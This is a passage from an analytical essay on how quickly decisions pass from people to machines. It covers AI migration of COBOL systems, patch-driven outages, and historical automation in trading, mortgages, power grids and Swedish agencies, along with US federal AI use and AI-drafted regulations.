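Ukraine has moved much faster with small drones. In 2024 its defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. By early 2025 analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Few such drones were used in the war's first months.

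War made the need urgent, as it did for synthetic rubber in the 1940s, but the drones also avoided most of the obstacles that slow a tax agency. A drone costs a few hundred dollars and doesn't have to work with a fifty-year-old database. If a new model fails, the unit loses one drone and tries another. Makers can also change its software within weeks, including the software that helps it follow a target. But Ukraine still fires Soviet-era artillery, so the drones have mostly added to the old equipment rather than replaced it.

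### Whether AI can rewrite the old code

In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, reportedly planned to rewrite the Social Security Administration's (SSA) COBOL code within months. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agency's systems contain more than 60 million lines of COBOL. Kelly warned in *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months* that a safe rewrite would take years and that a rushed one could put benefits at risk.

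By September 2025, the SSA had neither collapsed nor been transformed. ProPublica interviewed more than 35 current and recently departed SSA officials and staff, and described DOGE's time there as a missed opportunity in which the team pursued quick wins and publicity instead of deeper change. The episode is weak evidence about AI because the team doesn't seem to have seriously tested the idea. According to GovCIO Media, SSA officials later credited shorter waits and smaller backlogs to other technology upgrades, which an agency can make without replacing its core code.

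AI models have become much better at translating COBOL into modern programming languages. *Legacy Bench*, an early 2026 test by the software company Factory, found that models rarely succeeded in moving COBOL to Java, Rust or C++. In October 2026 OpenAI tested its models on moving COBOL programs into five modern languages without changing what the programs did, including how they rounded extra decimals and handled missing records. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 97.9 percent accuracy at high reasoning effort and 86.6 percent at low effort, according to 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026).

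Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) reports lower scores on a different set of programs. Each model received a working program and had to rebuild it in another language, without internet access, to pass tests it couldn't see. A checker gave zero to any submission that merely wrapped the original program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, passing about 70 percent of the tests at a cost of about $46 per program. In 120 migrations between modern languages, only Claude Fable 5 fully reproduced any programs, and it reproduced six. Moving COBOL to Java made up only a quarter of the overall score, so the results are weaker evidence about old banking code than about translation in general.

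A critical institution needs to know which translated programs are wrong as well as how many are right. If an agency translated 10,000 programs and 97.9 percent came out correct, 210 would be faulty, and staff would have to find them. OpenAI recommends expert review and full testing before anyone uses translated code in production.

Itaú Unibanco, Brazil's largest bank, said in October 2026 that AI agents had cut by up to 70 percent the time needed to move its mainframe batch jobs, such as daily closings and payment processing, to the cloud. IT Finanzmagazin's *GFT und Itaú Unibanco* (2026) points out that neither the bank nor its supplier, GFT, disclosed how long the work took before or how many jobs they had moved. They also said projects went up to 3.3 times faster, which is the same 70 percent reduction expressed as a speed. Itaú began moving its systems in 2018, so even with AI the whole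 program has already taken eight years.

The bank validated every rule that the AI extracted, and its experts kept control of the technical decisions, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). In a bolder test, Cisco, which makes network equipment, gave an engineer an unlimited AI budget to see whether a team of two can rework 98 percent of the company's old code within 24 months. The result won't be known until about 2028, but it should interest banks that spend up to 85 percent of their technology budgets on old systems.

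Savings of this size could change the decision about whether to replace a system. If AI cut the cost of the $200 million project in the earlier example by 70 percent, to $60 million, the expected cost would fall from $320 million to $180 million. The switch would then be worthwhile even with the same risk of failure.

### What stays slow after translation

Using AI to rewrite old code faster doesn't shorten the rest of a replacement project by the same proportion. Suppose a project takes ten years, including four spent understanding and rewriting code. If AI cuts those four years by 70 percent, it saves 2.8 years, and the project still takes 7.2 years.

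Testing takes much of the remaining time, partly because the code doesn't describe everything the system does. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, which draws on work with more than 400 companies, argues that AI needs context that source code alone can't provide. For example, a separate scheduling program may set the order of overnight jobs. A translated program can pass every test when run alone and still fail because it starts before yesterday's payments have arrived.

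Replacing an old system also requires moving its data. Old records often contain special codes, such as a birth date of 99/99/99 for someone whose age was unknown. The old program treats that entry as a special case, but a new database may reject it or calculate an absurd age. Staff have to find these entries and decide how to convert each one, sometimes without anyone who remembers why the code was used.

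Before replacing an old system, a careful institution runs it alongside the new one on the same transactions, and staff investigate every difference in the results. The comparison has to cover both ordinary days and rare events, such as the end of the financial year, a change in the law, or a bank holiday that falls on a payday. A difference may come from a mistake in the old program that people have relied on for decades, in which case someone with the authority has to decide whether the new system should reproduce it.

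AI can speed up much of the work of replacing an old computer system by writing tests, comparing the old and new systems' results and tracing the causes of differences. A tax agency could run ten years of past returns through the new system in days or weeks. That wouldn't show what happens when employers, banks and millions of taxpayers all use the system at once, and a real filing season comes only once a year. With good use of AI, a replacement that used to take ten years might therefore take five, but two would be surprising for a system as large and connected as the Individual Master File.

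### Security flaws and hurried patches

AI also makes old software more dangerous to keep, because it can find security flaws that people missed. Once a supplier publishes a correction, or patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using AI for this kind of analysis. Institutions therefore have to install patches quickly, which leaves less time to check whether they will break something else. The trading firm Knight Capital discovered in 2012 that a partial update can be worse than none.

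Several outages that month drew attention to this problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects the explanations that the institutions and officials gave.

| Date in November 2026 | Institution | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company had begun to install over the summer |
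| 13 | FAA | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, according to the agency; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The fault at the FAA stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years, and the bank's bug delayed customers' payments. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said neither AI nor AI agents had caused its outage.

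Only the NSA case has a reported link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the authorities urged everyone to update. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that the patching caused some systems to "not come back up" and that this happened at the NSA. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by helping to find flaws that people then hurried to fix. The other outages show that updates can bring down large systems, but they are not evidence that AI has made such failures more common.

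The pressure is likely to continue. Another company used AI to help find a bug in Java, a language common in large businesses. American authorities issued an urgent advisory about the bug on the same day as the NSA outage. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. If that gap lasts, institutions will have to rush more often.

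Some legacy systems can't be patched. GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency could not fix some flaws in its system without replacing it, because the manufacturers no longer supported the hardware. AI could therefore speed up replacement by making new code cheaper and old systems riskier to keep. It could also leave an agency too busy with urgent patches to work on the replacement, much as other priorities pulled IRS staff away from replacing the Individual Master File.

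### Working through the clerk's screen

An institution doesn't have to replace an old system before AI can use it. For example, a clerk who handles claims on a 1970s mainframe types a claim number into a window on an ordinary computer, reads a few fields and enters a code to approve or refuse the claim. An AI agent with the same access can take a screenshot, read the fields, choose and type the code, then check the next screen to confirm that the system accepted it. The mainframe receives the same keystrokes in either case, so nobody has to rewrite its COBOL code.

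For many years, companies have used simpler programs that follow fixed scripts to fill in the screens of old systems. These programs often broke when a field moved or an unexpected message appeared. Current models can read the message and adjust. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that combines better use of computers with training for professional tasks that take many steps. Such an agent can also read the letter attached to a claim, which a scripted program could not interpret and which the clerk may have relied on to make a decision.

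Old systems still limit what an AI agent can do. An agent that works through the IRS's Individual Master File can't see an account in real time if the file doesn't show it that way, and it can't log into a system that has no outside connection. It may also enter mistakes much faster than a clerk would, into a system whose designers expected people to type. These problems affect how well the agent decides and how many cases it can handle, but none of them requires a person to make the decisions.

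Laws, access rules and managers' trust in the agent are therefore better guides to how long people will keep making these decisions than the age of the computers. An agency could spend ten years planning to replace its mainframe but in the second year let an agent choose which code to enter. Similarly, an air force can use AI to help select targets for a bomber built in 1962.

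## Earlier decisions that passed from people to machines

People have already handed some large classes of decisions to machines, including how to match stock trades, whom to lend to and how much electricity each power plant should produce. Some records of these shifts count decisions, or something close to them, rather than equipment, but there are only a handful of cases and the records are patchy.

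### Stock trading in New York

Until 2006, most trades on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) went through a specialist, a person on the trading floor who ran the market in a particular stock. The specialist executed each trade by hand and could also buy or sell when buy and sell orders didn't match. Brokers on the floor decided when to reveal a customer's order and at what price.

Electronic trading at the New York Stock Exchange began in 1976, when a system called DOT started handling orders for 100 shares, according to *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007). Brokers and specialists on the floor still accounted for 70 percent of volume in 1990–91 and 55 percent in 1997. Their share fell faster after 2002, when the exchange began to show traders off the floor the list of waiting orders. It was just over 20 percent in June 2006 and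 less than 10 percent by mid-2007.

Electronic trading must have passed 10 percent of volume between 1976 and 1991, so its takeover time was between about 16 and 31 years. The pace was uneven. The substitution formula gives a takeover time of about 40 years based on growth in the 1990s, but less than six years based on growth between June 2006 and mid-2007.

These shares show who was trading, but not who executed the trades. The specialist normally executed even electronic orders. The exchange had offered automatic execution since 2000, but only for orders with a set price and at most 1,099 shares, and traders had to request it with a special code. A new system, the Hybrid Market, raised the limit to one million shares and made automatic execution the default. The exchange moved its stocks to the new system between 6 October 2006 and 24 January 2007, almost 90 percent of them in December.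 Execution thus passed to machines in less than four months, 30 years after the first electronic orders.

A change in regulation determined when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched to automated trading. An older rule stopped other markets from trading at a worse price than the NYSE's quote, even when a specialist needed many seconds to honor that quote. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, removed this protection for manual quotes. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) calls the new regulation an important impetus for the switch. There were also more orders than the staff could handle. Dan Labovitz recalls that clerks could not have typed 20 keystrokes a second, and that the conversion took more than two years and more than 200 software releases.

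The New York Stock Exchange lost trading to rivals even as it automated. Between January 2005 and October 2009, its average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds, while its share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79.1 percent to 25.1 percent.

Specialists still ran the auctions that open and close each day's trading, and they took over when a price moved so quickly that the system stopped executing automatically. Immediately after the switch, automatic execution was available 98.9 percent of the time. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) reported that regulators suspected newer markets without such human intervention had contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010.

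Trading firms also automated the choice of which orders to send. The SEC described firms that submit huge numbers of orders and often cancel a very high percentage of them. It also said that "high-frequency trading" has no settled definition. This makes it hard to calculate how long machines took to take over this decision.

### Credit scores and mortgages

A mortgage underwriter decides whether a lender should accept the risk of a loan. Underwriters' criteria, which include income, credit history, down payment and assets, have hardly changed since the early twentieth century (Duke University, 2021). Before automation, one serious problem in an application often led to a refusal, whatever the applicant's other strengths.

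Statistical underwriting weighs the problem against the strengths. Analysts use past loans to find which characteristics best predict repayment, and a computer then applies the resulting weights to each new application. In a common version of the method, *p* is the chance of default and

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …,

where each *x* describes the borrower or the loan and each *w* is a weight estimated from past loans. Suppose an ordinary applicant scores −4, which means a 1.8 percent chance of default. Missed payments add 1 and raise the chance to 4.7 percent. A large down payment subtracts 1.2 and brings it down to 1.5 percent. A lender that accepts risks of up to 2 percent would approve this applicant, whom an underwriter might have refused because of the missed payments.

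Fair Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958, but mortgage lenders were slow to rely on scores. That changed in July 1995, when Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual review, according to American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*. Lenders had a strong reason to agree, because Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae buy a large share of American mortgages from them. Both companies released automated underwriting systems the same year.

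Freddie Mac's automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, assessed 38,248 loans in 1995, 2.07 million in 1998 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to Mortgage Daily's *9.5 Million Loans Underwritten by Loan Prospector in 2003*. A refinancing boom caused part of that growth, so the share of loans assessed automatically is a better measure of automation. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reports that by 2002 about two-thirds of all home mortgages went through an automated system, including systems owned by lenders.

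If less than a tenth of mortgages went through such systems in 1995, the rise to two-thirds took at most seven years. That implies a takeover time of 11 years or less if automation was eventually going to cover every loan, and about seven or less if two-thirds was already close to the maximum. For loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), Inside Mortgage Finance's *AU Systems Take Hold in Government Market* reports an automated share of 29.9 percent in 2000 and an official forecast of 40 percent for 2001. These figures imply a similar takeover time of about ten years, but they are weak support because the second is only a forecast.

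Lower costs were part of the appeal. Freddie Mac said its underwriting software saved $300 to $650 in closing costs per loan, American Banker reported in *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Lenders still used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for about two-thirds of new mortgages in 2023, according to the economists Johnson and Tzur-Ilan.

Human underwriters still handled applications the software did not approve, and lenders kept considerable discretion. A few analysts at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gained influence, because a change to either company's system affects decisions at many lenders at once. There is too little data on credit cards and car loans to calculate a rate.

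### Balancing the power grid

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Early grid operators kept the two in balance with mechanical devices, telephones, hand-drawn charts and their own experience, according to Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople (2025), in *Calculating the Grid*. They also had to decide how much each plant should produce, a problem called economic dispatch. In its simplest form, the operator chooses outputs *P*ᵢ that minimize

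Σ*C*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ), subject to Σ*P*ᵢ = *D*,

where *C*ᵢ is the cost of running plant *i* and *D* is total demand. If no plant is at its limit and costs rise with output, the cheapest solution gives every plant the same cost for one more unit of output.

Suppose two plants must together supply 1,000 megawatts. One more megawatt-hour costs 20 + 0.02*P*₁ dollars at the first plant and 25 + 0.01*P*₂ at the second, where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are their outputs in megawatts. Both costs are $30 when each plant produces 500 megawatts. An operator who ran the first plant at 700 and the second at 300 would spend an extra $600 an hour, or about $5 million a year. A computer can find the cheapest split every few minutes, and the saving is easy to measure.

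Machines took over this work gradually. By 1965 analog and digital computers were helping control frequency, forecast demand and divide it among plants. Many utilities kept their analog machines long after digital ones were available, because early digital computers were too slow and had too little memory for the equations of a large network. Most points on a grid connect directly to only a few others, so nearly all the numbers in those equations are zeros. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at a federal power agency in Oregon, published a method that let a computer skip the zeros.

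Utilities were keen to use it because a blackout had cut power to 30 million customers in the United States and Canada in November 1965. The move from analog to digital computing and control sped up in the 1970s and was complete by the mid-1980s, less than 20 years after Tinney's paper. But this move replaced equipment, and many of the decisions had already passed to the analog machines. Without figures for the share of decisions that operators still made, nobody can calculate how long the machines took to take over.

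Software now typically recalculates power plant dispatch about every five minutes, and automatic controls adjust the plants' output in between. Operators still handle many emergencies, when the cheapest dispatch may be unsafe and the software's model of the network may be wrong.

### Taxes, benefits and student aid in Sweden and Norway

Sweden has unusually good records of automated official decisions. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) covers 13 agencies that made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019. Computers made 121 million of those decisions, or 82 percent, without an official looking at the case. Programmers had translated the law into a series of checks, which the systems applied without using AI. A case that failed a check went to a caseworker.

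Swedish agencies automated four decision procedures in the 1970s, three in the 1980s, six in the 1990s, 50 in the 2000s and 47 in the 2010s, according to the full Swedish version of Riksrevisionen's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen*. The student aid board automated its first procedure in the 1980s. Online forms probably helped later automation, since they catch mistakes before applicants submit them. The tax agency estimates that paper returns contain five times as many errors, such as missing information and wrong sums, as online returns.

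Sweden's social insurance agency began automating decisions on parental benefit in January 2014 to cut costs. Computers decided 28 percent of cases that year and 56 percent in 2019, while the cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor. If the share keeps following a logistic curve towards 100 percent, it will reach 90 percent about 13 years after the launch. If its ceiling is 70 percent, it would have reached 63 percent, nine-tenths of that ceiling, after about seven years. A lower ceiling is plausible because caseworkers make every decision to refuse an application, in full or in part.

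The tax agency probably began processing some income tax returns automatically in the 1980s. The automated share was 86.9 percent in 2015 and 89.7 percent in 2019, so it took 30 to 40 years to reach about 90 percent. Nobody recorded the share in the early years, so it is unknown how quickly machines took over.

The transport agency automated decisions on learner's permits for drivers in January 2010, when it took the work over from county governments. Computers were deciding more than half of the cases by 2012, but only 56 percent in 2019. The system sends some applicants to a caseworker because of medical conditions that are no reason for refusal. Fixing this requires reprogramming, which the agency said it could not afford.

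Norway's student aid agency, Lånekassen, processes three-quarters of applications without human assessment. It has invested in digital processing since the 1980s and serves 1.2 million customers with fewer than 400 permanent employees. The three-quarters share is a single recent figure, so it isn't enough to calculate how quickly the agency automated these decisions.

### A transfer that the law blocked

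Around 2017, Trelleborg became the first Swedish municipality to let a computer make decisions in its social services. Swedish law gave these decisions to municipal committees, which could delegate them to an employee. According to AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, everyone except Trelleborg and its lawyers took this to mean that a committee could not delegate them to a machine. A 2018 law did explicitly allow national agencies to automate decisions.

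By the end of 2019, 17 municipalities were using software to process applications for social assistance. The software typically gathered information and proposed a decision. When an official then signed the decision, a person still had formal authority but may no longer have had effective authority. In 2022, parliament gave municipalities more freedom to automate decisions.

### Comparing the transfers

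| Decision | What started or sped up the change | Recorded share | Takeover time | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on the NYSE | Wider access to order data, then the 2005 regulation | 30% electronic in 1990–91, over 90% in mid-2007 | 16–31 years | Some large or difficult orders |
| Executing NYSE trades | Regulation, rivals and order volume | Automatic by default for nearly all stocks by January 2007 | Under 4 months | Opening and closing auctions, sudden price moves |
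| US mortgages | Pressure from loan buyers, lower costs | About two-thirds in 2002 | 11 years or less | Applications the software would not approve |
| US credit cards and car loans | Credit scoring, sold from 1958 | No series | Data too thin | Unclear |
| Grid dispatch | The 1965 blackout, Tinney's method | No series | Data too thin | Many emergencies |
| Swedish parental benefit | Cost cutting | 28% in 2014, 56% in 2019 | 7–13 years, partly a projection | Refusals, unclear cases |
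| Swedish income tax | Unclear | 86.9% in 2015, 89.7% in 2019 | Data too thin | Errors, checks for fraud |
| Swedish learner's permits | Move to a new agency | Over 50% in 2012, 56% in 2019 | Data too thin; growth stalled | Refusals, many medical cases |
| Norwegian student aid | Investment since the 1980s | About 75% recently | Data too thin | The remaining quarter |
| Swedish municipal welfare | Blocked by law until 2022 | No series | Data too thin | The formal decision |

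The shares measure different things, so small differences between the takeover times mean little. Like Grubler's sample, the list also favors successful transfers.

### Why some decisions moved and others stayed

A large volume of similar decisions makes automation worthwhile, because writing a rule costs about the same for a thousand cases as for a million. Suppose a system costs 50 million kronor to build and saves 72 kronor per decision, the amount by which the cost of a parental benefit decision fell. It would pay for itself after about 700,000 decisions. The social insurance agency, with 3.3 million decisions a year, would recover the money in under three months, but a town with 5,000 applications a year would need 139 years. Several Swedish agencies told the auditors that small caseloads had kept them from automating. But volume doesn't explain when governments automated, because they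 had millions of tax returns to process long before they automated any.

Quick feedback seems to have mattered less. A grid operator can see within seconds whether supply matches demand, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default. Lenders still automated quickly, perhaps because they could test the software on old loans. Swedish agencies automated most of their decisions even though they rarely checked whether the results were correct. At the Swedish employment service, 10 to 15 percent of one system's decisions were probably wrong, according to Wills, in *Sweden*.

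Competition and lower costs pushed the NYSE and mortgage lenders to automate quickly. Automation can also happen quickly without competition. The Swedish social insurance agency has no rivals, but it automated 28 percent of parental benefit decisions in the first year. Competition has less effect when a rule protects the old method. The NYSE still had 79 percent of the trading in its listed stocks in January 2005, before the SEC removed the protection for manual quotes.

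The law can stop decisions from passing to machines, as it did in Swedish municipalities, but explicit permission isn't always necessary. Before 2018, only six Swedish agencies had specific permission to automate decisions, and others were already doing so without it, so lawmakers were partly catching up with existing practice.

Whether success could be clearly measured helps to explain which cases people kept. Computers took over lowest-cost dispatch and benefit claims that met every condition, while people still handled many emergencies and unclear claims. But institutions don't always wait until people agree that the machine does better. Hendershott and Moulton found that the Hybrid Market made trades faster but raised trading costs and short-term volatility. *Financial market design and the equity premium*, which covers the leading exchanges of 120 countries, found that electronic trading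 made it cheaper for companies to raise capital.

Decisions therefore seem to suit automation when they are numerous and follow clear rules, while the timing of the transfer seems to depend more on competition, cost pressure and law. These cases are too few to show how much each factor matters.

### Long waits and fast transfers

In the cases with usable dates, institutions waited decades before a transfer began and then completed much of it fairly quickly.

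| Transfer | Earlier use of a similar technology | Start of the main transfer | Wait | Duration once under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing NYSE trades | 1976, electronic orders | 2006 | 30 years | Under 4 months |
| US mortgages | 1958, credit scoring | 1995 | 37 years | 11 years or less |
| Swedish parental benefit | 1970s, other automated official decisions | 2014 | About 40 years | 7–13 years, partly a projection |

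The length of the wait depends on the starting date chosen. The computers of 1976 could not have run the NYSE of 2006, so part of those 30 years went into improving the technology. The table also leaves out decisions that machines have not yet taken over, so typical waits may be longer than those listed.

An estimate of how soon AI will take over a decision has to include both the wait before the transfer begins and the time the transfer takes. The wait may depend on an event such as a new law. Different factors can also affect the two periods. For example, a lower price might lead an agency to start sooner without making the remaining difficult cases any easier to hand over.

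### How today's AI differs

The Nordic systems apply rules that people wrote, and mortgage systems apply weights that analysts estimated for one narrow purpose. Both need information in a fixed format. For example, Lånekassen's *How is automatic processing of applications carried out?* describes software that combines the answers on an online form with data from official registers. A letter about an unusual family situation doesn't fit that process.

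Current AI models can read such a letter, so they could handle many of the cases that older systems pass to caseworkers, such as the harmless medical conditions that hold up learner's permits in Sweden. The same model can work on tax, benefits and loans, whereas Swedish agencies had to automate their 112 procedures one at a time. That could shorten the wait for many decisions at once and make automation affordable for a small town.

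AI is harder to check, however, than a rule-based system, which gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same and follows a rule that an auditor can read. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and the explanation it generates may not reflect how it produced the answer. An institution that trusts software to apply a written rule may therefore refuse to let a language model decide. Lånekassen says it does not use AI to decide applications, though it plans to use machine learning to choose which students to remind to report their address correctly.

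## What AI decides in government and the armed forces

Governments already use newer kinds of AI on a large scale, but mostly for work that leads up to a decision. The best public evidence comes from the United States, where federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year.

### The federal inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, published the 2025 list of federal AI uses in April 2026. It contains 3,611 uses, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that, where agencies gave a stage, nearly 60 percent of uses were in pilot or earlier stages. Agencies had retired about 9 percent, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased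 by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That leaves about three in ten, or roughly 1,100 uses, in full operation.

The list's rapid growth is a poor measure of how quickly agencies are adopting AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 percent in a year, while Brookings gets 69 percent because it starts from a higher 2024 total. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects. Without NASA, the rise on Brookings's figures is about 50 percent. The list also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and any AI that the cost-cutting team DOGE deployed, so it misses some of the highest-stakes uses.

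Agencies classed 445 uses, or 12.3 percent, as "high-impact". The label applies when an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Under President Biden, the test was wider and covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label. More than half of these lost it because the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. One of the 32 helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. An agent still decides what to do about each threat, but the sorting can determine which ones the agent gets to in time.

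Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they fell into categories that OMB presumes are high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision process, which is much easier to answer. Friedler has a point, because an agency applying the "principal basis" test has to judge who has effective authority, and few agencies can know that without testing staff with planted errors or having them decide some cases unaided. The 12.3 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of uses that have displaced human decisions. It includes systems that officials may often overrule and leaves out some that they may hardly ever question.

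### Chatbots, and agents without reviewers

Most officials who use AI at work probably use a chatbot. More than three-quarters of the largest federal agencies gave one to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, according to Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management. The State Department has its own, StateChat. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an estimate by Gray Barrett, a department official whose job is to promote the technology, that StateChat saves people about two hours a week on average, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. This saving doesn't show that officials have handed any decisions to AI, since a diplomat who asks StateChat to summarize a report is only taking advice.

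Rudolf Rojas, who manages technology programs and security at the Agriculture Department, wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, which is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation. At a conference in October 2026, he called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore".

Rojas said agents should have as few privileges and as small a role as possible. They should run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analyzed its networks and keeps a "demilitarized zone", a buffer between its internal network and the outside world. Staff would also monitor the networks and tools continuously. These are sensible ways to limit the damage an agent can do to a computer network, but they would not catch an agent that stays within its permissions and wrongly refuses a farmer a loan. Rojas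 seems to have had technology and security work in mind, and his remarks are not evidence that the department has handed decisions about farmers to agents.

Ajay Phogat, a technology adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same conference. He wants to keep people in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever does so is still responsible for what happens. The two officials disagree more about what is practical for an agency than about the danger. Rojas also wants the government to regulate AI, as it did railways and nuclear power.

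### Delegation because nobody is left

The reason Rojas gave is unrelated to how good the AI is. Suppose an office receives 1,200 AI recommendations a week and has 12 reviewers, each of whom can study 100. If three reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, 300 recommendations a week go through unread, so the AI makes a quarter of the decisions even though it has not improved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E*, the chance that the official has studied the case, has fallen from 1 to 0.75.

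Staff cuts also change which decisions agencies hand to AI. An agency that delegates because people have left will start where it has vacancies, rather than with the tasks AI did best in tests. The Transportation Department, which plans to draft safety rules with AI, had a staff of 57,000 when President Trump returned to office. Within about a year it had shrunk by almost 4,000 people, including more than 100 attorneys, ProPublica found. Some of those who left would have caught errors in the drafts.

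The economist Ben Zipperer argues that a company that replaces its staff with poor AI loses customers, but that the public sector lacks this check because people who need a pension can't go elsewhere. He made the argument on a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, where he also worried that officials would use AI as cover for cuts they wanted anyway.

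Staff cuts can also slow AI adoption. Brookings lists the shortage of skilled staff among the main obstacles and found only 160 federal advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise. Agencies need people to build, test and check AI systems, so an agency that has lost them may adopt fewer systems but supervise each one less.

### AI in rulemaking

A single federal rule can govern thousands of later decisions. To make one, an agency normally publishes a proposal, invites public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final version with its reasons. AI has been part of this process for years. Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania recalled on the same panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Software now does that quickly and fairly well. The Centers for Disease Control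 and Prevention uses generative AI to analyze comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

The Transportation Department wants AI to draft regulations as well. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials had shown more than 100 employees a version of Google's Gemini that could supposedly do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

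Tech Policy Press published an argument that under this plan AI would make decisions as well as draft rules. The plan may lead to that, but the evidence so far is limited. In the demonstration, Gemini's draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part. Officials elsewhere in the administration suspected that the department was engaged in marketing. A person would still formally sign what AI drafts, but how much that person decides depends on whether anyone has time within the 30 days to check for errors and omissions.

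DOGE proposed a tool, SweetREX, that would have gone further by reading every regulation of the Department of Housing and Urban Development and recommending whether to keep, delete or partly delete each one. Staff would make the final decision, but their instructions made elimination "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to write the reason in a spreadsheet, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. An employee who did nothing would in effect have agreed, so this is close to an arrangement in which AI acts unless someone vetoes it. DOGE also claimed that the tool could review 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for people. A former Labor Department official said that such reviews often took weeks even for urgent rules. The housing department's AI inventory doesn't list SweetREX, and nobody outside knows whether it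 has affected any rule.

### The dispute over disclosure

Agencies don't reveal which rules AI helped to write, and readers can't reliably tell from the text. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Ohio State University law professor Bridget Dooling argues that this leaves challengers without the facts they need to sue. The presumption of regularity makes the problem worse, because courts assume that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise.

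Agencies can reasonably reply that they never named the employees or contractors who drafted a rule either. Dooling accepts that outsiders can legitimately help, but thinks leaving drafters unnamed was tolerable only while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing.

Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that existing law may already require agencies to disclose their use of AI. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, agencies must reveal the critical facts behind a proposal and explain the assumptions of any computer model they used. Ascher concedes that this may not cover every use of AI. He wants agencies to disclose the prompts, the outputs and what staff did with them. That is much more useful than a statement that staff used Gemini, since only a comparison of the AI's draft with the final rule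 can show which choices the AI made and which staff made.

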